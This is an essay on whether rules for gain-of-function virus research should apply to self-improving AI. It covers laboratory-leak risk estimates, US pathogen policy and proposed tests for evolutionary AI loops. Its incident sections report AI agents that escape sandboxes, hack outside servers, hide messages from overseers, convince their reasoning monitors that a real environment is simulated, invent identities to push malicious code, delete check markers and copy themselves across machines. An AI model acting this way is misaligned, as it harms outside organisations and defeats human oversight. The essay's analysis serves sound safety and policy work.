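Incident reports would not replace advance review, since they arrive after something has gone wrong. They would also reveal little about gradual acceleration, because a company can double its pace without any single event that counts as an incident. But they would cost less than licensing and give regulators facts they now get mostly from company announcements. Borelli takes the gain-of-function comparison seriously and still prefers disclosure to prohibition.

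### What counts as self-improvement?

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. An AI company's research involves models, software, data, computing power and people, and it isn't obvious which of these has to improve which for the term to apply. If nobody can answer, a law that uses the term may be too vague to enforce.

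A law against "self-improving AI" could cover nearly all machine learning or almost none of it, depending on the definition. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, list seven meanings of "self-improvement" in AI research. The mildest is ordinary training, which changes only a model's weights. The most far-reaching is a system that designs ever more capable versions of itself. The list also includes loose uses of the term in the media and industry. Weston and Foerster classify AlphaEvolve as self-modifying, even though it does not change its own code.

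But their list also suggests a way to be more precise, because it separates the meanings by what the system can change: its weights, training data, objective, architecture or overall code. A regulator could ask companies which of these their agents may alter and which changes need a person's approval. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has started a project on this problem. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish recursive self-improvement from routine AI development, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. An agent that can change its successor's objective without approval seems a better candidate for them than one that speeds up a data-processing script, even if the second agent saves more time.

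Salvaggio also doubts that the recursion will work. Training with automatically checked answers has made models much better at coding and mathematics, but he thinks this doesn't show progress in the other skills that research requires. Agents built on the same model may keep converging on the same ideas. He cites an experiment in which agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote the papers judged the results. The agents handled the engineering but failed to abandon approaches that were clearly not working.

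The Darwin Gödel Machine gives him some support, since it stalled without its archive of varied agents. But the archive largely prevented this, so engineers can at least partly solve the lack of variety.

His doubts count more against forecasts of full automation than against overseeing companies now. METR measured its acceleration while people were still choosing the research questions and judging the results, so a company can move about twice as fast without agents that do either well. Toner and colleagues argue that experts disagree about whether progress will accelerate or level off because they hold different theories of how AI research works, and that new data may not settle the disagreement. A regulator who waits for experts to agree about recursion might not act until after it has happened. It would be easier to base a rule on things auditors can observe, such as the pace of progress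 and what agents have permission to change.

Weston and Foerster would rather keep people involved at every stage. They argue that humans and AI working together will reach superintelligence faster, and more safely, than AI working alone. If they are right about the speed, companies will have a commercial reason to keep researchers in the process. But they did not test their prediction. If full automation turns out to be faster, competition will push companies to remove researchers, and probably only a rule requiring human involvement would prevent that.

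### A waiting period as a checkpoint

Continuous research has no natural starting point for advance review, but a rule can create one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that on 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. He made the announcement alongside a delay in training the company's next model. Amodei also wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

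This is closer to biosafety review than an annual audit is, because it puts a pause between creating something and using it to create something else. The length of that pause determines what reviewers can do. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 77 days, which would fit within the longer end of Amodei's proposed range but not within 14 days. A second assessment of the same company should be quicker, and testing one model for specific dangers takes less time than measuring a whole company's progress. Even so, reviewers could do little more in two weeks than run tests prepared beforehand.

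A waiting period doesn't stop the research, since the company can keep using its older models. But the rule has to define what counts as a new model. A company that improved its model a little every week could argue that no single version was new enough to trigger the wait, and after a few months it might be using a far more capable system that nobody had reviewed. The rule would have to measure how much a model had changed since its last review, whether or not the company called it new.

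## Could a self-modifying AI system escape and spread?

A waiting period works only if a new model stays contained while people examine it. Virologists can't always count on this with a new virus, because one infected laboratory worker could start an epidemic before anyone notices. That is the main reason gain-of-function research has its own rules. Most laboratory accidents hurt only people in or near the building, and ordinary safety rules can deal with them. If accidents in AI experiments would also stay local, there is much less reason to copy the biological rules. But advance review might be worth considerable trouble if a system could escape and multiply, even if such accidents were very rare.

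### The calculation for a virus

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, showed roughly how to put numbers on the danger. They treated the risk from a year of laboratory work as a product:

$$\text{expected deaths} = P(\text{infection})\times P(\text{spread}\mid\text{infection})\times \text{deaths in a pandemic}$$

The chance of a laboratory infection was estimated from accident reports from American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Four people caught infections in biosafety level 3 laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, which implies a chance of at least 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. In simple models, such an infection has a 5 to 60 percent chance of spreading widely. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance per laboratory-year of starting a pandemic.

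Past influenza pandemics infected 24 to 38 percent of the world's population, which was about 7 billion in 2014. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the virus would kill 1 to 60 percent of the people it infected. These figures give about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. (The article prints 2 million and 1.4 billion, but the 2 million is probably a mistake, since it doesn't fit the final result.) The final result is 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. This is a long-run average, and in nearly every year nobody would die. Records from a US government institute's laboratories showed about one infection per 100 full-time worker-years, which led to a higher estimate of 10,000 to over 10 million deaths per worker-year.

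Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the two ferret projects, replied in January 2015. Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started from the same American reports and concluded that his laboratory, with ten workers, would cause an infection that spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. He got there through a series of reductions:

- None of the four infections involved a virus, so he put the infection rate below one in 70,000 worker-years.
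- He divided this by 10 for sealed cabinets, training and a rule that people handle animals in pairs. He acknowledged that nobody had measured the effect of these measures.
- Vaccinating the staff would prevent about 65 percent of the remaining infections, and antiviral drugs after any exposure would prevent 80 percent of the rest.
- If someone caught the virus anyway, they would shed 100 times less of it, thanks to the vaccine and drugs. Quarantine would cut their contacts from about 100 to one at most, and a virus adapted to ferrets would spread at most half as well between people.

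Fouchier's estimate of the chance of an escape is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. His estimate is lower by a factor of about 2,000 for the chance of infection, multiplied by a factor of about 20,000 for the chance of spread.

In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby call several of his reductions arbitrary. They also accuse him of double counting, because many workers in the original accident records already had vaccines and prompt treatment. Their most important objection concerns human error, as in three recent accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention where staff sent dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory, believing it was harmless. Sealed cabinets and vaccinated staff at that laboratory do not protect people at the laboratory that receives the material.

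Fouchier's multiplication works only if his safeguards fail independently. If one infection in 100 goes unnoticed, quarantine and prompt treatment can't reduce the overall risk more than a hundredfold, because they don't help with the unnoticed infection. Fouchier is right that an average over many laboratories may be a poor guide to an unusually careful one, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agree that his precautions deserve some credit. But the figure of 33 billion years comes mostly from multiplying so many assumptions together.

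*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a later assessment in which the consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002 to 0.1 percent per year. That is lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, which was for a single laboratory, but far closer to it than to Fouchier's.

### The same calculation for an AI experiment

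The corresponding product for an AI experiment is

$$\text{expected harm} = P(\text{leaves})\times P(\text{persists and copies}\mid\text{leaves})\times\text{harm}$$

Here "leaves" means the system gets out of its test environment. The middle step is harder for software than for influenza, which only has to reach another person. An AI system has to find a computer that can run it, gain access, install itself and keep running while people try to remove it.

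The incidents of 2026 provide some data on the first term. The only evidence on the second comes from staged tests, and there is no evidence on the third comparable to the record of past pandemics.

### Models that reached real systems

In the clearest escape, unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models were stuck on very hard security exercises and went looking for the answers. They used previously unknown software flaws to get from isolated test machines onto the internet.

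Agents that OpenAI had set to work separately began leaving each other notes on an internal server on 12 May. An internal team noticed some of the notes later that month, but the people who handled a security problem in July didn't know how significant they were. They rebuilt the server, which happened to wipe the notes, and the agents soon found another way to leave messages. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, 68 days after the first note and about a week after the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

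Other developers then checked their own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude models entered the real systems of outside organisations. A configuration mistake had left internet access open, although the models' instructions said they had none, so they reached these systems without breaking out. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before the public registry removed it.

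Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. But in a September assessment, which added a seventh run, it concluded that its models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which the institute deliberately gave agents internet access. Agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. One agent invented several identities to try to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. According to Axios, Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing.

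The intrusions at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all happened during security tests in which people had asked the models to break into something and had switched off some of the usual safeguards. None came from an evolutionary experiment, and none of the three accounts describes a model copying itself to an outside machine. In the Washington Examiner, Borelli called such incidents AI's own version of "lab leaks", although in these cases the models' actions reached the outside world without releasing anything that could reproduce there.

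The OpenAI case is still relevant to self-improving systems because the behavior began in ordinary training runs. Agents in those runs found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet without permission. Over the course of one run, these messages and attempts to probe the environment's limits became more frequent, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced the probing. Training strengthens whatever earns a high score, although it isn't Darwinian evolution.

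Impossible tasks seem to have made the break-in worse. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises in the test, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the break-in. An evolutionary search could create a similar situation, since it keeps selecting for higher scores after the legitimate improvements have run out.

Nobody has published the rate of such incidents for self-modifying agents in a sandbox, and the rates for other settings vary widely. The rate was about one run in 12 in AISI's tests and one in 23,500 in Anthropic's first review. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious, which would make the rate about one in 69 million. The highest rate is more than five million times the lowest because AISI counted hard security tests with open internet access, while Anthropic's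 wider search included routine work of all kinds.

The evidence is better on what lowers the risk. When OpenAI ran a model with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure in these exercises could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. These safeguards are a little like Fouchier's sealed cabinets, though OpenAI has quantified their effects.

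But AI safeguards can fail together too. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had argued that its surroundings were simulated, and this persuaded the monitors as well.

### Can a system copy itself?

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent setting up a complete, working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy includes the model's weights, the agent's code and the software needed to run them.

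*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could break into a prepared machine, transfer a model to it and get the model running. Qwen3.6-27B, a freely available model that runs on a single data-centre chip, succeeded in 33 percent of the runs in which it didn't refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent, compared with 6 percent for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. The Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

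Copies could also make further copies. In one demonstration, the smaller Qwen model received a single prompt on a machine in Canada and then spread through machines in the United States, Finland and India in under three hours.

The researchers had made it fairly easy for the agent to copy itself. Each machine had a planted weakness, no active defences and a suitable chip, and the agent was prompted to attack a specific machine and copy itself there. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable machines with suitable chips would probably be the main obstacle on the real internet.

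For copies to multiply, each has to produce more than one successor, on average, before someone shuts it down. If a copy makes $k$ attempts and each succeeds with probability $s$, the condition is

$$ks>1.$$

At a success rate of 33 percent, a copy would need slightly more than three attempts on average for one success. A larger Qwen model succeeded only 6 percent of the time at the third machine in a chain, so it would need about 17. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so even 17 attempts could fit into a day. No published test has measured whether a copy could find that many suitable and badly defended machines.

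A system also has to try to copy itself. Air and colleagues note that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even though models' measured ability to do it rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. In another experiment they cite, more than half of the models tested attempted it when they had access to a cluster of computers and were under pressure to keep a service running. In one of the experiments that Müller and colleagues cited against Boudry, models copied themselves without explicit prompting, but the researchers had already given them access to the target. Even without a drive to reproduce, an agent as persistent as the ones at OpenAI might copy itself because a second copy would help it finish a task.

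Spreading is also different from evolving. Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a model that copies its weight file exactly produces no variation for selection to act on. Hintze tested several other ways for language models to reproduce. Tiny models evolved when their offspring inherited copying errors, and one lineage became perfect at a simple task. When other small models copied and mutated their own weights, most mutations were harmful, and twelve populations independently switched mutation off and stopped evolving.

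Training a successor from scratch is expensive for larger models. Hintze used a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, small by current standards, to train a new one from scratch. After about two days on a rented chip, the new model's advantage over guessing on standard benchmarks was only about a third of its parent's. A large escaped model would therefore be more likely to spread as identical copies than to start evolving.

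A self-modifying agent could copy its edited instructions, tools and memory along with its weights, a possibility that Hintze's experiments leave out. In tests by Air and colleagues, the copies included the agent's code and original prompt. An escaped lineage could therefore vary even if its weights never changed.

Hintze also expects the covert spread of a large model to be easy to detect, because large models need so much computing power. Air and colleagues are less confident, since AI data centres move large models all the time and companies typically take ten days to notice an intrusion. Both could be right, because a transfer of over 100 gigabytes would stand out in a small office but not in a data centre.

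Small programs may be the more immediate risk from evolutionary experiments. Hintze warns that someone with few resources could already breed a tiny replicator to exploit a security weakness. He recommends precautions like those in the study, where the evolving programs had no network access.

### How software differs from a virus

Lipsitch and Inglesby could base their death tolls on past pandemics and recorded infections, and the resulting range still spanned a factor of nearly 100. Nobody has a comparable range for an AI system that spreads by itself. In the 2026 incidents, the models mostly took credentials and private data, and one deleted some records. Those incidents are little help in estimating the harm from a system that keeps running and copying itself for months.

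Some differences between software and viruses make an AI system's escape easier to contain. A software fix can be ready within hours and protects everyone who installs it, while a new vaccine takes months. Large models also need scarce chips, so most computers can't run them. Virologists can't switch off a virus that a colleague has carried home, but in the 2026 incidents the models were still running on machines that the testers controlled. AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of the first alert.

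That advantage disappears once a system copies itself to machines that the laboratory doesn't control. Fouchier argued that adapting a virus to ferrets could make it less dangerous to people, as has happened when scientists grew other viruses in unusual hosts. Copying a model doesn't weaken it in this way, because every copy is exact. Copying a file also costs very little, and smaller models are becoming more capable, so the shortage of chips offers less protection each year.

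Containment is also weaker in a networked AI laboratory than in a virus laboratory, because the AI laboratory is permanently connected to the outside. A respiratory virus has to leave the building in a person, an animal or a sample. OpenAI's test machines had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages and was connected to the internet.

A laboratory could create a physical barrier by disconnecting its machines from all outside networks. But many published self-improving systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, depend on commercial language models that run on another company's computers. Researchers would have to switch to models they can run themselves, which are usually less capable. That seems a reasonable trade-off for experiments that could produce a system able to copy itself.

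Escapes can also go unnoticed, as laboratory infections do. One of Anthropic's incidents took place in January, but the company did not find it until August. The incidents it disclosed in July affected three organisations. Anthropic had reached two of them by then, and neither had detected the intrusion.

### The comparison with computer viruses

Boudry considers computer viruses the closest thing we have to feral AI. Some alter their own code to avoid detection. A new virus may outpace defenders for a while, but they usually catch up long before it has infected every computer. This contest has gone on for decades without a truly catastrophic outcome. Boudry expects the same of feral AI, although he accepts Müller and colleagues' comparison with antibiotic resistance.

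Self-copying software has circulated for long periods without bringing down the internet. Ordinary defences also worked in some of the 2026 incidents. The public registry automatically removed the malicious package, and a maintainer rejected suspicious code.

But an ordinary computer virus can use only the methods its author gave it. A virus that scrambles its code looks different each time but gets in the same way, so one fix can stop every version. A system that can plan may look for another way in. In the demonstration by Air and colleagues, the model found a different weakness on each machine, although its prompt contained no attack code. OpenAI's agents built a new message channel after losing the old one. In AISI's test, when someone publicly questioned the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

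Defenders will also have AI that can plan, and they would probably have more computing power and wouldn't need to hide. But they would still have to notice an attack. Some of the agents at OpenAI refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, and a few took steps to stop others from transferring private data, but these refusals didn't prevent the break-in.

Boudry makes an exception for a rogue AI that improves itself so fast that it wins permanently before anyone can respond, though he finds this scenario very implausible. He may well be right, but a permanent win is a demanding standard for deciding whether an experiment needs review. Humanity has survived every influenza pandemic so far, and governments still have good reason to prevent a laboratory from starting one.

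## Can the dangerous experiments be defined in advance?

To stop a laboratory from starting a pandemic, a government has to tell researchers in advance which experiments need permission. American officials have tried four definitions of these experiments since 2012. Their record is useful for AI because each new definition addressed a weakness in the earlier ones and introduced another.

### From listed pathogens to consequences

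Under the rules of 2012 and 2014, a project counted as dual-use research of concern only if it involved one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and could produce one of seven listed effects, such as making the agent spread more easily or resist treatment. According to The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released*, the 15 included avian influenza and Ebola, and federally funded scientists who worked with them had to alert their institutions to potential concerns.

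The list of pathogens took almost no judgement to apply, since a laboratory knows which pathogens it holds. But Associated Press' *US issues new rules for university germ research* (2014) pointed out that the list left out the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. The rules would not have covered a team that set out to make the MERS virus more transmissible, though they would have covered the same work on H5N1. A relative of the SARS virus caused the next pandemic. One university official told Associated Press that her campus was already considering the question more broadly, and guessed that the government would eventually expand the list.

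In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services added a definition of potential pandemic pathogens that didn't depend on names. It covered pathogens likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. Klotz and Koblentz wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the department would use the new rules to decide whether to fund experiments like the ferret work. They thought the principles were reasonable but wanted a stronger review process. An unlisted virus could now qualify, but someone had to judge how it was likely to behave in people, or predict this if the virus didn't exist yet.

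The 2024 policy combined the two approaches, with one category for dual-use work on listed agents and another for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more studies would need special review, though fewer than under a 2023 proposal. Marc Lipsitch, the epidemiologist whose risk estimates Fouchier disputed, gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of *The New York Times*. He found it clearer and more specific than the old guidance, but disliked how little the public would learn about the research under review. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy's success would depend on how health officials interpreted it.

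Officials had little chance to interpret the 2024 policy. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but that same week President Trump issued an executive order calling for a replacement. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, then withdrew its instructions for the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). Universities had already written plans and procedures to comply.

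In the meantime NIH used a definition from the order, which the University of Maine reproduced for its researchers. It covered work on an infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease "by enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility". Several experts immediately criticized the order's wording as vague and too broad, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, so officials had more than a year to respond before they published the full policy.

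### The policy of July 2026

The U.S. Government policy of 20 July 2026 moves, in its own words, from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". It bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which has a two-part definition. The research must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of these outcomes:

- making the harmful consequences of a biological agent worse, which includes creating mirror organisms (hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's usual molecules);
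- disrupting a useful immune response to the agent, or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
- making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other interventions, or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
- creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

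The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are nearly the same as the seven effects in the 2012 and 2014 rules. The main change is the removal of the list of pathogens. UCLA (2026) tells its researchers that the policy is a new framework for high-risk life-science work. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the change as a move from a limited list of regulated pathogens to the potential consequences of research.

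Without the list, which experiments are covered depends mostly on the condition about consequences. Scientists routinely adapt human viruses to mice to study them, and taken literally, this changes which hosts a virus can infect. Whether the work is forbidden therefore depends on how bad the result could be. The policy's examples of serious consequences include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity. Harm to tourism, hunting or fishing can add to the total. A dangerous publication can also count, even if nothing leaves the laboratory.

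A second category, potential dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could lead to one of the seven outcomes and to serious consequences. It can still get federal money after outside review. The process runs as follows:

1. Before applying, the lead scientist states in writing whether the project falls into either category. The university certifies the statement.
2. If the project might qualify, the scientist and an institutional review entity of at least five experts write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. They add a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks if an agency is considering the project for funding.
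3. A single independent review body for the whole government examines the project and sends the agency a recommendation, if possible within 90 days. Emergencies and national security can justify a 30-day review.
4. The funding agency decides. If it pays for the project, the institution's reviewers check at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan.

The independent body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists reported nothing to review. Under self-reporting alone, only projects that researchers had already recognised as risky would be reviewed.

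The duty continues after the work starts. If a funded project might meet the definition of dangerous research, the scientist has to stop immediately and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours. Scientists or institutions that violate the policy can lose their current federal funding and be banned from new federal life-science money for up to five years. These penalties apply to failing to recognise and report an unexpected result as well as to lying. The policy also makes compliance "material" to the government's payments, a term from the law on false claims for federal money.

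The policy is much more lenient toward computer work. It lets scientists use software to design new biological agents unless the work involves a foreign entity of concern, and applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. The White House science office will convene an interagency group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this monitoring with a ban on funding biological research that uses AI. Because the group will focus on the use of AI in biology, it won't cover self-modifying or evolutionary AI unless someone applies it to biology.

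The exemption makes some sense for pathogens, because a design can't infect anyone until a laboratory turns it into a living organism, and reviewers can naturally intervene at that step. For a self-modifying agent, the gap between a design and a working system can be very small. When the Darwin Gödel Machine wrote a new version of its code, the software could run that version within the same round. Training a large model from scratch is closer to the biological case, because it takes a long time and a lot of hardware.

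### Clear standard or vague wording?

The U.S. Government says the policy replaces several complex and subjective standards with "a single, clear standard", but critics think it is far from clear. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, a *Science* article (Reardon, 2026), Lipsitch says the "error bars" on how officials could implement the policy run "from too permissive to too restrictive". A general dislike of regulation can't explain his complaint, since he has long wanted tighter rules and had praised the 2024 version for being specific.

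The policy defines "has the potential" as a likelihood that relevant experts would consider non-trivial, and excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Work with a "substantial risk" of one of the seven outcomes is barred. The policy sets no numerical threshold for either term. Suppose a virologist thinks an experiment has a 5 percent chance of making a virus more transmissible. That is probably non-trivial, so the project needs review. But reviewers might disagree about whether 5 percent is substantial, and the answer would decide whether the government can fund the work at all.

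The policy's rules for potentially dangerous work are also in tension with the plan that each such project needs. The policy allows the work after review, but defines the plan as one that ensures no dangerous gain-of-function research takes place, and adds that it is not a plan for allowing even *potential* dangerous gain-of-function research. The intention is probably that scientists redesign the experiment until the danger is gone. But when an experiment's outcome is uncertain, the only way to ensure this is to choose a different experiment.

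Gronvall is harsher than Lipsitch. She told Reardon that she thinks the policy is meant to put a chill on anything to do with infectious diseases. In its description of the policy, the government denies any intention to impede basic or applied research, and we can't tell from the text what the drafters privately wanted. But the penalties could have a chilling effect even if nobody intended one. Suppose a five-year ban would cost a laboratory $5 million and a review would cost it $250,000 in delays. The laboratory would then have a financial reason to flag any project with more than a 5 percent chance of breaking the rules, or to study something else. If most laboratories reason this way, the review body will have to assess many harmless projects, and laboratories will abandon some useful ones before review.

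In Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of the *Science* article, Gronvall makes the more basic objection that researchers can't always predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. She and Lipsitch both fear that the uncertainty will discourage work with hardly any risk of causing disease. Some of the projects NIH had already paused under the interim definition concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. The American Society for Microbiology supports strong oversight too, but in ASM (2026) it objects to the broad categories because shutting down the research they cover would hamper the country's response to outbreaks.

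Agency guidance could answer some of these complaints by giving examples or a number for "substantial". The policy allows 180 days for guidance in one passage and 120 in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) committed the agency to 120 days, which ended on 17 November, counting from the date on the policy. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still listed the guidance as a future change and told institutions to keep watching for it. The list stops a day before the deadline, so it can't show whether NIH met it, but it does show that universities spent nearly the whole period preparing to comply without guidance on the definition.

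### Rana and Singh's test for an evolutionary loop

AI has no official definition of dangerous self-modification to criticise. The most specific scientific proposal is the July 2026 letter by Rana and Singh, who want regulators to ask whether the system around a model contains a working evolutionary loop. At a minimum, this means assessing five properties:

- **Replication:** the system copies itself or creates new instances autonomously.
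- **Inheritance:** prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies persist in later versions.
- **Variation:** the system changes through rewriting, fine-tuning, merging, making tools or modifying itself.
- **Selection:** something favours certain versions, such as rewards, benchmarks, user engagement, sales, survival or success at evasion.
- **Access:** the system can reach its surroundings through browsers, command shells, cloud resources, robots, an institution's workflows or similar channels.

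Rana and Singh then list conditions for releasing a system. It must not acquire cloud computing on its own or deploy itself without supervision. Developers should be able to revoke each variant of an agent, and should sign each one so that others can verify its origin. The agent should run in a sandbox, with an independent log of its high-risk actions. It should also pass shutdown tests that developers specify beforehand, including under conditions unlike those it was trained for.

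Most of these conditions are permissions and engineering requirements. A reviewer can check whether an agent has a sandbox or an account for renting computers without predicting what it will evolve into. The shutdown tests are harder to interpret because, as with all tests of complex AI, passing them gives limited information about how the agent will behave in other situations.

The five properties are less precise, because Rana and Singh don't specify how many must be present or how strongly. Their example of why the assessment is urgent is Continual Harness, the Pokémon-playing system, which copies nothing during a run. So either they don't consider copying essential, or they think a system can deserve attention before its loop is complete.

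The test also fails to separate breeder scenarios from ecosystem scenarios, a distinction Rana and Singh themselves praise. Their selection property covers both benchmarks, which people set, and survival or evasion, which nobody needs to set. A regulator who recorded only that a system met the selection criterion would not know which scenario it was in.

### Four cases

Four cases help show the test's strengths and weaknesses. The first is a student's genetic algorithm that evolves school timetables by keeping 100 candidates, scoring them for clashes, and combining and mutating the best. The second is the Darwin Gödel Machine. The third is an OpenClaw-style assistant that works with its owner's email and files and edits its own memory and instructions. The fourth is an AI company where agents write most of the code, run experiments and help train the next model, while people choose the main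 research questions.

| Property | Classroom algorithm | Darwin Gödel Machine | Self-editing assistant | Company research system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | Unclear: a fixed loop makes the copies | Unclear: a fixed program makes the copies | No, unless it starts helper agents | Unclear: staff and software both start new agents |
| Inheritance | Unclear: offspring inherit, but only parts of a timetable | Yes: code | Yes: memory and instructions | Yes: code, tools and training data |
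| Variation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Selection | Yes: a score | Yes: coding benchmarks | Unclear: nothing compares rival versions | Yes: benchmarks and sales |
| Access | No | Unclear: a command shell inside a sandbox | Yes: email and files | Yes: internal computers and software |
| Clear yes | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Yes, if unclear answers count | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The result depends on a rule that Rana and Singh don't supply. If a system needs all five properties and unclear answers don't count, none of the four qualifies. If unclear answers do count, the company and the Darwin Gödel Machine qualify. Requiring only four properties and counting unclear answers would also cover the student's homework. Requiring three clear answers works best, since it excludes the timetable program and includes the others, but it doesn't distinguish a research agent in a sandbox from an assistant with full access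 to someone's inbox.

Much of the uncertainty comes from the phrase "autonomous replication or instance creation". In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents wrote their children's code, but a fixed program chose the parents and ran the children. The system replicated autonomously if "autonomous" means that no person approved each copy, but not if it means that the agents decided when to reproduce. Müller and colleagues' argument is about people losing control of copying, so a definition would have to specify which meaning applies.

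For the assistant, the answer depends on how much of its surroundings one includes. A single assistant that edits its memory has no rivals, so there is little selection. But if thousands of owners exchange memory files and add-ons and copy the ones that seem to work, useful or appealing instructions spread and others disappear, even though no single assistant has changed what it does. An inspector who looked at the assistants one at a time would miss this selection.

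The company scores highest, which fits the argument that much of the risk lies there. But an ordinary software firm could get the same score, because its agents might also write tools for one another, keep the ones that pass tests and have access to the firm's computers. A regulator can use the test to identify systems that deserve attention, but it doesn't measure how capable they are, and a capable model in this position is far more worrying than a weak one.

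The test is more useful if it considers the ability to evolve separately from access, instead of adding up all the properties. Replication, inheritance, variation and selection determine whether something can evolve, while access determines what it can affect. This separation gives sensible answers in most of the four cases. The timetable program has an evolutionary loop but no access, so a regulator can leave it alone. The Darwin Gödel Machine has a loop and limited access, so the main question for reviewers is whether the sandbox is good enough. The assistant has wide access but, on its own, an incomplete loop, so it is mostly a security problem until people start sharing its parts. The company case combines a loop with wide access.

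The release conditions sometimes settle a case that the properties leave open. The OpenClaw agent that reportedly added instructions to its own configuration file every night arguably deployed a new version of itself without supervision. An assistant that runs directly on its owner's accounts also fails the sandbox requirement. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's experiment with fake tool calls, an agent could delete the markers that the check relied on, so the log wasn't independent. But conditions that apply at release would come too late for models a company uses internally. To work as advance review, they would have to apply before a system's first run.

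### A five-level scheme from China

In the same month, a Chinese newspaper published a proposal that gives different work different rules. The *Economic Observer*'s *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), whose title means roughly "When AI starts building itself", is an essay and not an official standard. It criticises the plans of OpenAI and Anthropic for starting from a model's capabilities and the risk of catastrophe, without controlling the separate parts of the self-improvement loop. Its own scheme has five levels:

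| Level | What the AI does | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary help with research | No extra limits |
| 2 | Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal | Isolated operation and logs |
| 3 | Proposes its own hypotheses and changes its structure | Limited resources and compulsory outside testing |
| 4 | Does most of the research and development | A special licence and continuous audits |
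| 5 | Full recursive self-improvement | In principle no unsupervised development; the highest security and joint international assessment for every experiment |

There are also four "gates". One limits an AI's authority to modify itself and do original research, another controls its access to key resources, and a third prevents the same system from carrying out every stage of the loop, including judging the result. The fourth requires human approval for every major change before deployment. The essay adds duties such as keeping tamper-proof logs, reporting anomalies promptly and carrying liability insurance that matches the level.

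The scheme's main advantage over a yes-or-no definition is that some safeguards still apply when reviewers misjudge a system's level. If they put a level 3 system in level 2, it still has to run in isolation and keep logs. The rule separating the stages is also more precise than most proposals. It would have forbidden the arrangement that let an agent edit the logging its own test depended on, even if nobody had predicted that an agent would do so. Strictly applied, it would also stop a company from relying on a model to check code that the same model wrote.

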